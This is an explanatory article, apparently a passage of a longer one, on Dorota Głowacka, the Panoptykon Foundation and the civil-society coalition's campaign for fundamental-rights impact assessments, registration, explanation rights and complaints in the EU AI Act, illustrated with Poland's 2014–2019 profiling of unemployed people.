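# Dorota Głowacka, Panoptykon and fundamental-rights safeguards in the EU AI Act

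## Głowacka, Panoptykon and the Commission's 2021 proposal

The EU AI Act is a regulation that sets rules for artificial intelligence systems according to the risk they pose to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. In between, human-rights and digital-rights organisations campaigned for stronger protection for affected persons, meaning people who are subject to decisions made with the help of an AI system, such as benefit claimants or job applicants. They also wanted more duties for the organisations that use these systems. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights organisation in Warsaw where Dorota Głowacka is a lawyer, took part in the campaign.

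### Głowacka's work and the public record

Głowacka is an Advocacy & Litigation Expert at the Panoptykon Foundation. According to the foundation's undated staff page, *Our team*, she specialises in precedent-setting court cases and in advocacy on the regulation of large technology companies, and is interested in free speech and online privacy. She studied law at the University of Lodz, including doctoral studies. Before joining Panoptykon, she led the Observatory of Media Freedom in Poland, a project of the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights. According to *Dorota Głowacka*, a speaker biography published by the Latvian festival Festivāls LAMPA, she also worked as a national expert for the research network of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and coordinated a working group on data protection in a Council of Europe project. Her background is therefore in free expression and privacy law,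 whereas the Commission took much of the AI Act's structure from product safety.

Głowacka co-wrote one substantial text on AI policy, *Digital technologies as a means of repression and social control* (Głowacka, Youngs and colleagues, 2021). It examined how governments outside the EU use technology against their own populations and what EU foreign policy could do about it. The European Parliament's human rights subcommittee had requested the study, and Głowacka's main co-author, Richard Youngs, is a scholar of international relations. They described the spread of data collection powered by AI and automated decision-making as the main global trend of recent years, in fields from public services to policing and immigration. Their main concerns were that such systems can amplify existing biases and that outsiders often cannot see how a system reaches its result. They found that international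 law had no comprehensive binding instrument written for AI, and that its traditional notions of "victim" and "harm" fitted the technology badly because automated systems affect wide groups of people whose boundaries are hard to draw. They recommended that everyone in the EU, including Parliament, push for a binding instrument.

The team completed the English manuscript of Głowacka and Youngs's study on 23 April 2021, two days after the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, and the Parliament released the study on 18 May. The study has a different subject from the Act. It is good evidence of what its authors jointly thought about AI and human rights in general, but it is not a position on the Act.

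No known text on the Act itself appears under Głowacka's own name. Katarzyna Szymielewicz, Panoptykon's co-founder and president, coordinates its advocacy on technology regulation in Poland and the EU. Karolina Iwańska worked on platforms and AI at the foundation before she moved to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Filip Konopczyński is the named author of Panoptykon's main English analysis of the negotiations, "One Act to Rule Them All" (August 2023), and of an article on ChatGPT from February 2023. Panoptykon lists both on his author page. The foundation's April 2023 appeal to members of the European Parliament uses a collective "we", and a coalition backed the joint civil society statement of November 2021.

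The European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* lists pieces with comments from Panoptykon that four Polish outlets ran after negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. One headline refers to an unnamed "ekspertka" (female expert), who may be Głowacka, Szymielewicz or someone else. Panoptykon's positions on the Act are those of the foundation or the coalition, and an outsider cannot tell which of them Głowacka helped to draft.

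### Panoptykon and the profiling of unemployed people

The foundation's name is the Polish word for the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Young lawyers founded Panoptykon in 2009. According to a profile published by UODO, Poland's data protection authority, they were motivated by opposition to the idea that new technology is a universal remedy for social problems. At first they monitored draft laws on citizens' data and intervened where they saw a threat to privacy or freedom.

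One of their campaigns concerned a tool much simpler than most of what is now called AI. In 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a scoring system for job centres that sorted every unemployed person into one of three "profiles". In an opinion on the draft rules, Panoptykon Foundation (2014) explained that the profile would be based on two variables, a person's distance from the labour market and their readiness to enter it. It also noted that the draft left open the list of personal data officials could use to measure these variables.

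Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher on human rights and technology, described how the profiling system worked in *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The system used 24 pieces of data about each person. Job centres collected some of them at registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. A clerk at a computer collected the rest in an interview. The interview questions sounded open but had fixed answers. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work, for example, had 22 possible answers. Each piece of data carried between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the person's profile, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. About 2% of unemployed people were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

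Panoptykon published a report on the system in October 2015, based on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016), the foundation's later summary, argued that the scoring led to discrimination because it considered factors such as disability and place of residence. It called for transparent criteria, rules set in law and not only in internal regulations, and a right to appeal the result.

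Two of Niklas's findings matter for the later argument over the AI Act. The first is that clerks used the tool in different ways. The ministry had designed it to advise them and expected them to make the final decision, but many treated the computer's answer as final. Others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. The same software therefore had quite different effects depending on who used it. The second finding is that the authorities treated the algorithm as confidential, so people could not know which of their circumstances had counted against them. The interview questions became public only after Panoptykon intervened, and the scoring rules only after a court judgment.

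Much of this evidence comes from the campaigners, since Niklas based his article on the Panoptykon report. Poland's data protection authority and trade unions also criticised the system, and by early 2018 even the government admitted that it had problems. The Polish Ombudsman, the Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2016), challenged the rules before the Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny), citing the constitution's protection of private life and its requirement that statute govern the collection of personal data. The Tribunal ruled in June 2018. In a separate, unanimous decision, it notified parliament and the minister of gaps in the law on how job centres set a profile. Poland dropped the profiles in 2019.

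Niklas concluded from the case that a person subject to an automated decision should have a legal right to detailed information about it and to human intervention. Niklas also suggested that independent bodies able to evaluate risks to human rights could approve such algorithms before public administrations use them. These suggestions, made in 2018, concerned welfare offices in one country. When the Commission proposed rules for the whole EU in 2021, organisations like Panoptykon could check whether they included anything similar.

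### How the EU made the law

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU legislation but cannot pass it. Its proposals go to the elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states' governments. Each settles its own position, and the two must then agree on a single text, usually in closed negotiations with the Commission called trilogues. The text becomes law once both have formally approved it. A regulation, unlike a directive, then applies in every member state without a national law to put it into effect.

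The AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to law. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, the Council adopted its position in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Negotiators then worked from the rival drafts for about six months, according to EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023). They reached a political deal on 8 December 2023 after more than 36 hours of closed-door talks, according to ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The text was still unfinished, and officials worked out crucial details in technical meetings over the following weeks. The Parliament approved the regulation in March 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most of its duties due to apply later.

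While Parliament and Council are forming their positions, campaigning organisations can read drafts and propose amendments. During trilogues, they depend largely on leaks and sympathetic negotiators. A demand that neither institution has taken up by then has little chance of reaching the final text.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission chose a risk-based approach, in which the duties attached to an AI system depend on the risk category the law assigns it. When it presented the proposal, the Commission described four levels of risk.

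- **Unacceptable risk.** The Commission wanted to ban a short list of practices outright. One was social scoring by public authorities, where an authority rates people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and the rating leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.
- **High risk.** These systems would be legal but subject to the main requirements of the Act. Software that sorts job applications is an example.
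- **Limited risk.** Here the only new duty was openness. People talking to a chatbot, for instance, would have to learn that they were dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** Everything else, such as spam filters, would face no new obligations. The Commission expected most AI systems to fall into this group.

Nearly all of the proposal's obligations applied to the second level, high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it was, or was part of, a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a medical device. It was also high-risk if its intended use appeared in Annex III, a list of uses in fields such as employment, education, public benefits, policing and migration. From the start, that list included systems that decide who is eligible for public assistance.

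For high-risk systems, the Commission divided responsibility between two parties. The provider is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a bank, employer or welfare office. The 2021 text called the deployer the "user", which was confusing because the word also suggests a member of the public. People affected by a system were neither providers nor users, and the proposal gave them no right to an explanation of a decision or to complain to an authority.

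One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a public agency builds a tool for its own staff. A deployer could also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it changed the purpose of a high-risk system or substantially modified it.

The proposal placed most obligations on providers. Before a high-risk system reached the market, its provider had to set up a risk-management process, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people could oversee it. The provider then had to show that the system met the requirements, and for most Annex III uses it could do this check itself. The EU regulates many products this way, from toys to machinery. The approach makes sense because the manufacturer, unlike a small employer that buys recruitment software, knows how the product works and is the only party that can correct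 a flaw in its design.

Deployers had far lighter duties, most of which were in Article 29 of the proposal. They had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operated and keep the automatic logs that they controlled. If they controlled the input data, they had to make sure it was relevant to the system's purpose. If they had reason to think the system posed a risk, they had to inform the provider or distributor and suspend use. They also had to report serious incidents.

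Article 29 referred to one broader assessment, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already required organisations to complete one before they processed personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. Deployers would have to use the provider's information when they prepared a DPIA. The Commission did not propose a new assessment, so deployers would not have to examine, before using a system, how their particular use might affect people's rights to equal treatment, social security or a fair hearing.

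The same division shaped the proposed EU database. Under Article 51, a provider would have to register an Annex III system before placing it on the market or putting it into service. Under Article 60, the Commission would run the database and the public could access it. Each entry would identify the provider, describe the system's purpose and list the member states where it was available. For systems used in policing and migration, the provider would not have to upload the instructions for use. Deployers would not have to register, so the database would show which systems were on offer in a country but not which organisations were using them.

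Poland's points-based profiling system might well have qualified as AI under the proposal's broad definition, which extended to expert systems and statistical methods. The ministry, which introduced the system, would probably have been the provider and the job centres the deployers. The ministry would have had to document and test the scoring and publish an entry in the database, a real improvement on rules that came out only after a court case. The job centres would have had to follow the ministry's instructions and keep their logs. An unemployed person could have looked up the system and read what it was for, but would have had no right under the Act to learn why they had been placed in the third profile or to challenge the placement.

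## The case against fixed risk categories and the demands of 2021–2022

On 30 November 2021, seven months after the Commission published its proposal, a coalition of civil society organisations responded with a joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). Panoptykon drafted it with nine other organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, and organisations that work on disability, migration, criminal justice and consumer protection. The drafters counted 114 signatories. The Austrian group epicenter.works (2021) counted 115 in its launch notice, and by 2022 the coalition was citing 123.

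The signatories addressed the Parliament, the Council and the member states' governments, all of which could still change the text. Some of their nine goals went beyond the relationship between deployers and affected persons, such as wider bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition, accessibility for disabled people, and reporting on AI systems' energy use. The demands that would have mattered most to someone like a profiled job seeker in Poland concerned impact assessments, public registration, explanations and complaints. These demands were based on a criticism of how the Commission had sorted AI systems by risk.

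### Why the coalition called the approach "dysfunctional"

The signatories called the Act's risk-based approach "dysfunctional" because it assigned systems to categories in advance, although risk also depends on the context of use. They also objected that the Act provided no way to update some of the categories.

EDRi had already made the argument about context in its submission to the Commission, *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), to which Panoptykon contributed. It gave the example of a facial recognition system in a shopping centre, which could meet every technical requirement in the Act and still violate data protection and discrimination law, or enable mass surveillance, once in use. When the coalition reused the example in 2022, it changed the technology to facial authentication, which checks whether a person is who they claim to be.

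The harm an AI system causes can depend heavily on who uses it. Suppose a company sells face-matching software that wrongly rejects one genuine person in a hundred. If an employer with 200 staff installs it at the office door, it turns away about two people each morning, and a receptionist lets them in. If a welfare office uses the same software to confirm the identity of 100,000 claimants before paying them, about 1,000 fail the check, and some miss a rent payment while they wait for an official to correct the mistake. If the software makes more errors with older faces or darker skin, people from those groups will be overrepresented among the 1,000. The provider can measure the error rate, but the welfare office knows who its claimants are and what happens to those who fail.

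EDRi added that AI systems may continue to learn after the provider has assessed them, so an assessment before sale covers the system only as it was at that moment. It also doubted that providers were the right people to judge their own systems, because they had a financial interest in finding that the systems complied and often lacked the expertise to assess the effects on people's rights.

The proposal also limited how the risk categories could be updated. The Commission could add new uses to Annex III, but only under the eight existing headings, such as employment or policing. It could not have created the new headings the signatories wanted, such as healthcare and insurance. The proposal had no procedure for extending the lists of banned practices or limited-risk systems, so the EU would have had to amend the law itself to add to them. Academic critics shared some of these concerns. *How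 the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha, 2021) called for an amendable list of high-risk systems and argued that the proposal left too much discretion to providers on politically charged questions.

AlgorithmWatch's launch notice, *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, said that if the EU adopted risk categories, it had to be able to update every list. The coalition did not ask lawmakers to abandon the categories, but proposed using the Annex III procedure for the other lists too, with written criteria for adding to them.

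Better updating of Annex III would help the law keep pace with technology, but it would not solve the problem of context, because a longer list would still treat careful and careless users of a listed system alike. The coalition relied on new duties for deployers to address that problem, but its main proposal, the impact assessment, applied only to systems that were already high-risk. For all other systems, the signatories asked only that the law encourage a preliminary assessment. An unlisted system that was harmful in only one setting could therefore still escape the main safeguards.

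### A fundamental rights impact assessment before use

The coalition wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using it, setting out in writing how that use might affect people's rights. The signatories reasoned that a provider cannot foresee a system's full effect during its own checks, because much of the risk comes from how and why others use it.

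In 2022 the coalition drafted the demand as legal text. EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a working draft that Panoptykon and eight other organisations helped write or supported, proposed two new articles. Article 29a would require a deployer to define the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" before putting a high-risk system into use. Article 29b set out the assessment itself.

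Under Article 29b, the deployer would have to state the system's purpose and where and for how long it would operate. It would have to check that the use was lawful and set out the likely direct and indirect effects on fundamental rights. It would also have to identify any specific risk to marginalised people, the effect on the environment and any other harm to the public interest. It would then explain how it planned to reduce each harm and how well it expected those measures to work. If it could not find adequate measures, it could not use the system. The duty would apply again to each new deployment.

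Before deciding whether to go ahead, the deployer would notify the relevant authorities and interested organisations, including equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, data protection authorities, trade unions and employers' organisations. They would have six weeks to respond. If the Article 29a assessment showed a particular risk to one group, the deployer would also have to contact organisations representing that group. A deployer that went ahead would publish the results in the EU database. Where the GDPR already required a data protection impact assessment, the deployer would carry out both assessments together.

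This might have changed how the Polish profiling system was used. Because its scoring took account of disability, a job centre would probably have had to name disabled people as an affected group and invite a disability organisation to comment before it profiled anyone. The centre would also have had to consider what would happen if clerks treated the computer's answer as final, as many did.

The coalition also argued that if the law relied on providers to detect and fix every problem, it would strengthen large technology companies and let them set the terms on which public services operate. EDRi pointed out in its 2021 submission that Article 29 would legally bind a government agency to follow a private supplier's instructions. The coalition cited the Dutch interior ministry's impact assessment on human rights and algorithms as evidence that governments were willing to put duties on the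 organisations that use AI.

The coalition distrusted providers who assessed themselves, but the FRIA it proposed would also be a self-assessment, by an organisation that had usually already decided it wanted the system. The organisations consulted could comment but not veto. The proposal therefore relied heavily on publication, which would let journalists, campaigners and regulators compare a deployer's predictions with what happened later. The draft also allowed market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product rules, to use the assessment in an investigation.

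### Registering uses as well as products

The signatories called the proposed EU database a "promising opportunity" but objected that only providers had to register, so the public could not use it to find out who was using a system, where and for what purpose. They wanted each deployer to register before using a system and to name itself, the provider, the purpose and context of use, and the people it would affect. The same entry would include the results of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Providers would also have to publish more information, including a system's general logic and main design choices.

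In the 2022 draft, EDRi and its partners went further. Building on recommendations from AlgorithmWatch, they proposed that public authorities register every use of AI, whatever its level of risk, because authorities have a special role and special responsibilities. A public register would also partly address the problem of context, since it would reveal harmful uses that nobody had thought to include in Annex III. The draft made no exception for trivial uses, so public bodies would have to register even spam filters and translation tools.

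### Notice, explanation and the right to complain

Article 52 of the proposal required that people be told about the use of chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation (software that sorts people by physical features) and deepfakes, but not of high-risk systems as such. The coalition found this hard to justify. A person would learn that they were chatting with a machine, but not that a machine had helped to assess their CV or benefits claim.

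Panoptykon's website hosted a separate paper on this article, *Meaningful transparency for people affected by AI*, which the coalition later linked to. The joint amendment draft proposed that deployers notify everyone exposed to a high-risk system. It extended the duty to systems that profile people or influence their access to goods and services, such as personalised pricing, even if they were not high-risk. The notice would have to state the system's purpose, point to further information and tell people that they could ask for an explanation.

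The right to an explanation would apply to any decision that had legal effects or otherwise significantly affected someone, if an AI system had made it or helped to make it. On request, the deployer would have to give:

- the reasoning behind the system's output in that person's case;
- the personal data or other information that had most influenced it;
- the group into which the system had placed the person;
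- whether people in similar circumstances had received the same result and, if not, why;
- whether a human had been meaningfully involved, and how far the output had influenced the decision;
- how to complain.

The usual reply was that the GDPR already gave people such a right. The coalition answered that legal scholars disputed whether Article 22 of the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Even if it did, the article covered only decisions made solely by automated means. In Polish job centres a clerk formally made the final decision, so an unemployed person could easily have fallen outside the rule even where the clerk simply accepted the score. The comparison with similar cases would probably have been the hardest item on the coalition's list to supply, because the deployer would first have to decide which cases counted as similar.

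An explanation is of limited use without a way to seek redress, so the draft let affected persons complain to a national authority, which would have three months to investigate and report the outcome. They could go to court if the authority failed to act, and they could claim compensation from a deployer that had broken the rules. They could also ask a public interest organisation to complain for them.

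Such organisations could also bring complaints on their own initiative, without a named victim. The coalition argued that people often do not know a system has assessed them, and that those who do struggle to prove how it treated them. Discrimination law adds to the difficulty because it protects only certain characteristics and because one person can see little evidence of indirect discrimination by an automated system. An organisation that collects many cases is more likely to find the pattern. Panoptykon had gathered evidence this way for its report on the profiling system.

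### Parliament's draft report of April 2022

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees published a joint draft report on 20 April 2022, with the first amendments from the co-rapporteurs, the two members who led Parliament's work on the Act. In *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, the coalition compared the draft with the 2021 statement and found progress on most of its demands, but also one large omission.

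The co-rapporteurs had given deployers new duties on data quality and human oversight but had left out the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The coalition argued that without an assessment before use, the Act would offer no meaningful framework for holding deployers accountable.

The draft partly met the coalition's demands on registration. It would require public authorities, but not private companies, to register their uses of high-risk systems. The coalition pointed to the labour market, where a private employer's software can decide who gets an interview. It also repeated its call for authorities to register all their uses of AI.

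The draft gave individuals a right to complain to national authorities and to seek a remedy. It also required deployers to tell people when a high-risk system made or assisted a decision about them. The coalition welcomed both changes but wanted the notice to say more. It criticised the draft for giving people no right to an explanation and public interest organisations no way to trigger an investigation.

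The co-rapporteurs had also accepted part of the criticism of fixed categories. Their text let the Commission change the headings of Annex III and add new ones. It added more uses to the annex, including decisions about health and life insurance. The lists of banned and limited-risk systems remained closed.

### The case for the Commission's approach

The European Commission had defended its design in the *Explanatory Memorandum* that accompanied the proposal in April 2021, before the coalition attacked it. It argued from proportionality, the principle that EU law should impose no more than its aims require. It had compared options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. It chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, because this would target the most likely violations of rights and keep compliance costs low.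 It warned that higher costs would raise prices and slow the adoption of useful systems. Most respondents to its public consultation had explicitly supported a risk-based approach.

The memorandum also contained an answer to the argument about context. The Commission classified systems by their intended purpose, so the category depended on "the specific purpose and modalities" of use as well as on what the software did. A program that ranks people would be high-risk if its provider sold it for selecting job applicants, but not if the provider sold it for ranking chess players.

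This is a good answer where the purpose differs, but not where two organisations use the same system for the same purpose with different results, as the Polish job centres did. The argument about cost does not refute the demand for a fundamental rights impact assessment in principle, because the coalition also confined that duty to high-risk systems. The Commission's options differed mainly in how many systems the rules would cover and whether the rules would be binding, and none tested a different division of work between providers and deployers. Proportionality is a stronger objection to the coalition's wider demands, such as registering every public use of AI, and to a six-week consultation before each new deployment by a small employer.

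In August 2021, AI industry associations from seven countries, including Fundacja Digital Poland, raised different objections in a joint response, the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that the definition of AI was so broad that it could cover almost any software. They welcomed the risk-based approach but found the categories unclear, and warned that small companies would struggle to apply them without detailed guidelines.

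The associations had a fair point about clarity, and the coalition's demand for lists that the Commission could change more easily might have made planning harder for small firms. Written criteria would have reduced that problem but not removed it. However, a narrower definition carried a risk for affected people, because simple software can do serious harm. The Polish system, which added up points, might have fallen outside a definition limited to machine learning. The associations recognised this difficulty and asked that the Act's bans and duties also cover other measures with an equivalent effect. They were close to the coalition on biometric identification in public spaces, where they wanted a broader ban with no exemptions for criminal investigations.

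After the Act passed, Martin Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the law was not risk-based enough. Ebers, a legal scholar at the University of Tartu in Estonia, supports risk-based regulation but objects that lawmakers considered the possible harms of AI systems without weighing them against the benefits, and that they chose the high-risk uses by political compromise, with little empirical evidence. EU law on medical devices, by contrast, lets a manufacturer justify some risks by showing that the benefits outweigh them. CCIA Europe, the technology industry association that commissioned the study, used it in *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024) to press for a lighter application of the Act. The association's role is a reason to read the study with some care, but readers can check Ebers's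 arguments against the law.

Ebers and the coalition both object that the Act sets the level of risk from a list rather than case by case. Ebers adds that the list covers harmless tools in sensitive fields and misses risky ones elsewhere. They disagree about the remedy, as the coalition wanted deployers to look for harms the list had missed, whereas Ebers wants regulators to ask whether the benefits justify the harms.

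Weighing benefits is difficult when the harm is a violation of someone's rights. Faster payments for most claimants do not make it lawful to discriminate against a few, and Ebers accepts that risk analysis tends to focus on the average person and can overlook severe harm to individuals. His criticism still exposes a gap in the coalition's draft. Under Article 29b, deployers would have had to list harms and ways to reduce them, but not what people would lose if the organisation kept its old procedure, which might be slower or just as biased.

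## Parliament's vote and the negotiations of 2023

The Council adopted its position on the AI Act in December 2022, six months before Parliament. Two of the Council's changes would have left more AI systems outside the Act's main requirements.

The first concerned high-risk status. The Commission's proposal classified every system intended for a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. The Council's text would exempt a listed system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers would have to apply this condition themselves, at least at first, because they needed to know which rules applied before selling a system.

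The condition might have exempted a tool like the one Poland used to profile unemployed people. The labour ministry could have argued that the score was accessory because a clerk formally made the final decision.

In *One Act to Rule Them All* (2023), an analysis for the legal website Verfassungsblog, Filip Konopczyński of Panoptykon objected that the condition treated a "moderate" risk of violating fundamental rights as compatible with EU law. His objection overstates the legal effect, since data protection and discrimination law would still apply to an exempt system. However, the system's provider would not have to meet the Act's testing and documentation requirements, which can reveal a violation.

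The Council's second change excluded national security from the Act. The Commission had proposed to exclude only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Konopczyński warned that the wider exclusion would cover intelligence agencies and, in some cases, police and prosecutors. A government that called someone a threat to national security could then decide for itself whether the Act protected that person. The governments had a legal argument for the exclusion, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. But the treaties do not define national security, so the effect of the exclusion would depend on how broadly governments interpreted the term.

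Parliament did not add a national security exclusion to its own text. In a July 2023 joint statement, *EU Trilogues*, published by Amnesty International, Panoptykon and its partners asked negotiators to reject the Council's exclusion. They had not needed to ask for this in 2021, when the proposal contained no such exclusion.

### What Parliament adopted

On 28 April 2023, as Parliament prepared to vote, Panoptykon published *AI Act* (2023), a short appeal to MEPs to put fundamental rights first. The appeal linked to a longer joint letter, *European Parliament* (2023), which is also on Amnesty International's website. Panoptykon had drafted the letter with 13 other organisations, and about 75 signed it. Głowacka is not a named author of either text.

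Most of the letter repeated the 2021 demands, including a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before each deployment of a high-risk system. The signatories also responded to the Council's condition by asking that classification provide "no loophole for providers to circumvent legal scrutiny".

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 29a of its text would require deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure such as traffic management and energy supply. Much of the article followed the coalition's 2022 draft, including most of the assessment's required contents and the six-week consultation. A deployer unable to produce a detailed plan to reduce the harms could not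 use the system and would have to inform the provider and the national authority.

Parliament made the duty lighter than the coalition had wanted. Small and medium-sized companies would have to complete the assessment but could skip the consultation. In similar cases, deployers could reuse an earlier FRIA or rely on an assessment by the provider. Only public authorities and "gatekeepers", the large online platforms designated under the EU's Digital Markets Act, would have to publish a summary of the results. Parliament also set no standard for how effective the plan to reduce harm had to be, whereas the coalition would have barred deployers from using a system unless they found adequate measures.

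The same group of deployers would have to register their use of high-risk systems in the EU database. They would have to identify themselves and the system, state its purpose and where and when it would be used, and explain how humans would oversee it. Other deployers could register voluntarily. A job seeker could therefore have looked up a job centre's scoring system, but might have found nothing about a private employer's recruitment software. Providers would have to add a basic explanation of each system's logic, as the coalition had asked.

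Deployers would also have to tell people when an Annex III system made or helped to make a decision about them. If the decision had legal or similarly significant effects and the person believed it had harmed their rights or well-being, they could ask the deployer for an explanation, which would have to cover the system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the input data. This right extended to cases where a human made the final decision, so it could have helped people whom Polish clerks had profiled. The coalition had also asked that deployers say whether people in similar circumstances had received the same result, but they would not have to do so.

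Under Parliament's text, people could complain to a national authority, and go to court if it did not handle the complaint or left them without news for three months. Parliament did less for public interest organisations. It added the AI Act to the laws covered by an EU directive on collective actions, but that directive protects consumers, and a benefit claimant dealing with a welfare office is not obviously a consumer. The article on complaints to authorities mentioned only "natural persons or groups of natural persons". An organisation like Panoptykon might therefore have been unable to challenge an AI system used in welfare on its own initiative.

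Finally, Parliament lengthened Annex III. It added systems that:

- influence decisions on eligibility for health and life insurance;
- monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests;
- seek to influence how people vote;
- recommend users' posts on very large social media platforms;
- forecast migration movements and border crossings.

Parliament removed some predictive policing uses from the annex's list of high-risk uses because it wanted to ban them. It also let the Commission add new headings to the annex, as the coalition had wanted. But it attached its own "significant risk" condition to the whole list, so even with a longer annex, some listed systems might fall outside the high-risk rules.

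### Konopczyński's view of the result

In August, Konopczyński wrote that Parliament's text was a significant improvement, and that the FRIA and the new procedural rights would not have been possible without the campaigns of organisations in the EDRi network, to which Panoptykon belongs. He was describing his own side's success, but the drafts partly support him. The co-rapporteurs' report of April 2022 contained no FRIA, whereas the text Parliament adopted drew heavily on the coalition's draft. It is unclear from the drafts whether members would have reached a similar result without the campaign.

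Konopczyński objected that Parliament treated a company's internal checks as equivalent to an outside audit, so developers and deployers would "self-police". Parliament had largely kept the Commission's design, in which most providers of Annex III systems checked their own compliance, though the Commission could later require outside assessment. Konopczyński also doubted that people could complain effectively, especially about a public body, because even with a right to complain they would need technical information and help from specialists. He thought the right to an explanation was too narrow because it applied only to high-risk systems, while AI was becoming common in ordinary consumer products.

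Konopczyński's account of registration is less reliable. He wrote that systems which private companies created and used in only one country would appear in national databases, which would reduce transparency. Parliament's text provided for a single public EU database and no national ones. Providers would have to register every high-risk Annex III system there, even if they sold it in only one country. Konopczyński may have been thinking of a different rule, under which a provider that considered its system exempt would notify its national authority, or a new EU AI Office if the system was for use in several countries. The gap in Parliament's text was that most private deployers would not have to register their use of high-risk systems.

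### Letting providers judge their own systems

Parliament tried to control the "significant risk" condition with this notification rule. Its text defined a significant risk by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by whether it could affect an individual, many people or a particular group. The Commission would publish guidelines with examples. A provider that believed its listed system posed no such risk would send a reasoned notification to the authority, which would have three months to object. The provider could sell the system in the meantime, but could be fined if it had misclassified the system.

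Some kind of exemption was justified because Annex III covered any system intended for recruitment, which could include a tool that only schedules interviews. Requiring full technical documentation for such a tool would cost money and protect hardly anyone. Parliament's procedure would have given authorities a record of every claimed exemption and required them to report each year on how many notifications they received and what they decided.

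The coalition opposed the condition in both forms. *EU Trilogues* argued that it would let developers decide "without accountability or oversight" whether the Act applied to them, and would encourage larger companies to classify their systems' risk too low. The first objection was overstated for Parliament's version, which provided for notification and fines. Still, an authority with few staff might not examine a notification within three months, and the provider's own judgement would then stand.

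The coalition had changed its position on risk categories since 2021, when it called the Commission's approach of using a fixed list "dysfunctional". In July 2023 it asked negotiators to restore the Commission's "clear, objective" classification. The two positions are compatible, because the coalition had wanted more flexibility to add protections, while the new condition let providers avoid them. The July signatories also called for clear duties on providers of general-purpose AI, which other companies can adapt to many tasks, so that smaller providers and deployers would not carry obligations better suited to the original developers.

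Parliament's own legal service gave a negative opinion on the exemption, the news site Euractiv reported in October 2023. It objected, among other things, that relying on providers' own assessments would create legal uncertainty. The negotiators kept the exemption, which became Article 6(3), but replaced the open-ended test with a short list of circumstances, such as narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. They also added safeguards. A system that profiled people would always be high-risk, which would probably have ruled out an exemption for the Polish scoring system. Providers claiming the exemption for other systems would have to document their reasoning and register the system. The negotiators dropped Parliament's three-month review.

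Friedl and Gasiola, writing on Verfassungsblog (2024), thought the safeguards too weak. People tend to defer to a computer's output, so even a "preparatory" system can strongly influence the final decision, and authorities might lack the resources to investigate exempt systems. They would have preferred providers to apply for a waiver. An authority would then have made a decision before the system was sold, though this would have delayed providers of harmless tools.

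### Did a FRIA repeat the data protection assessment?

Companies objected to the Act's cost and to particular duties. As the trilogues began, more than 150 representatives of European companies, including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, published an open letter against it. According to Konopczyński, they considered the rules restrictive and harmful to innovation. He listed the FRIA among the provisions that lobbyists for large technology companies were trying to weaken, but he did not connect the letter to it.

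Opponents of the FRIA argued more specifically that other rules already served the same purpose. They pointed to the GDPR's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and to the AI Act's own rules, which would require providers to manage risks before sale and report serious incidents afterwards. If these rules were enough, a FRIA would only add paperwork.

Alex Lawrence-Archer of the data rights law firm AWO answered these objections in a legal opinion, *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (2023). He wrote it for a client, and it appeared on the website of Avaaz, a campaign group that had signed the coalition's letters. He accepted that a DPIA and a FRIA overlapped, since both describe a planned use, assess the risks and set out measures to reduce them. But he mainly argued that a DPIA would not always be required or cover the same harms.

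A DPIA applies only to the processing of personal data. Lawrence-Archer described a border agency that uses records of past boat routes to predict where migrants may need rescue. If the system misses an area, the agency sends no patrol there and people may drown, yet the agency needs no DPIA because it has processed no personal data. This example fits Parliament's text well, because Annex III now included migration forecasting. His example of a railway that uses AI to raise fares at busy times is weaker. Parliament had not listed ticket pricing as high-risk, so the railway would not have needed a FRIA either.

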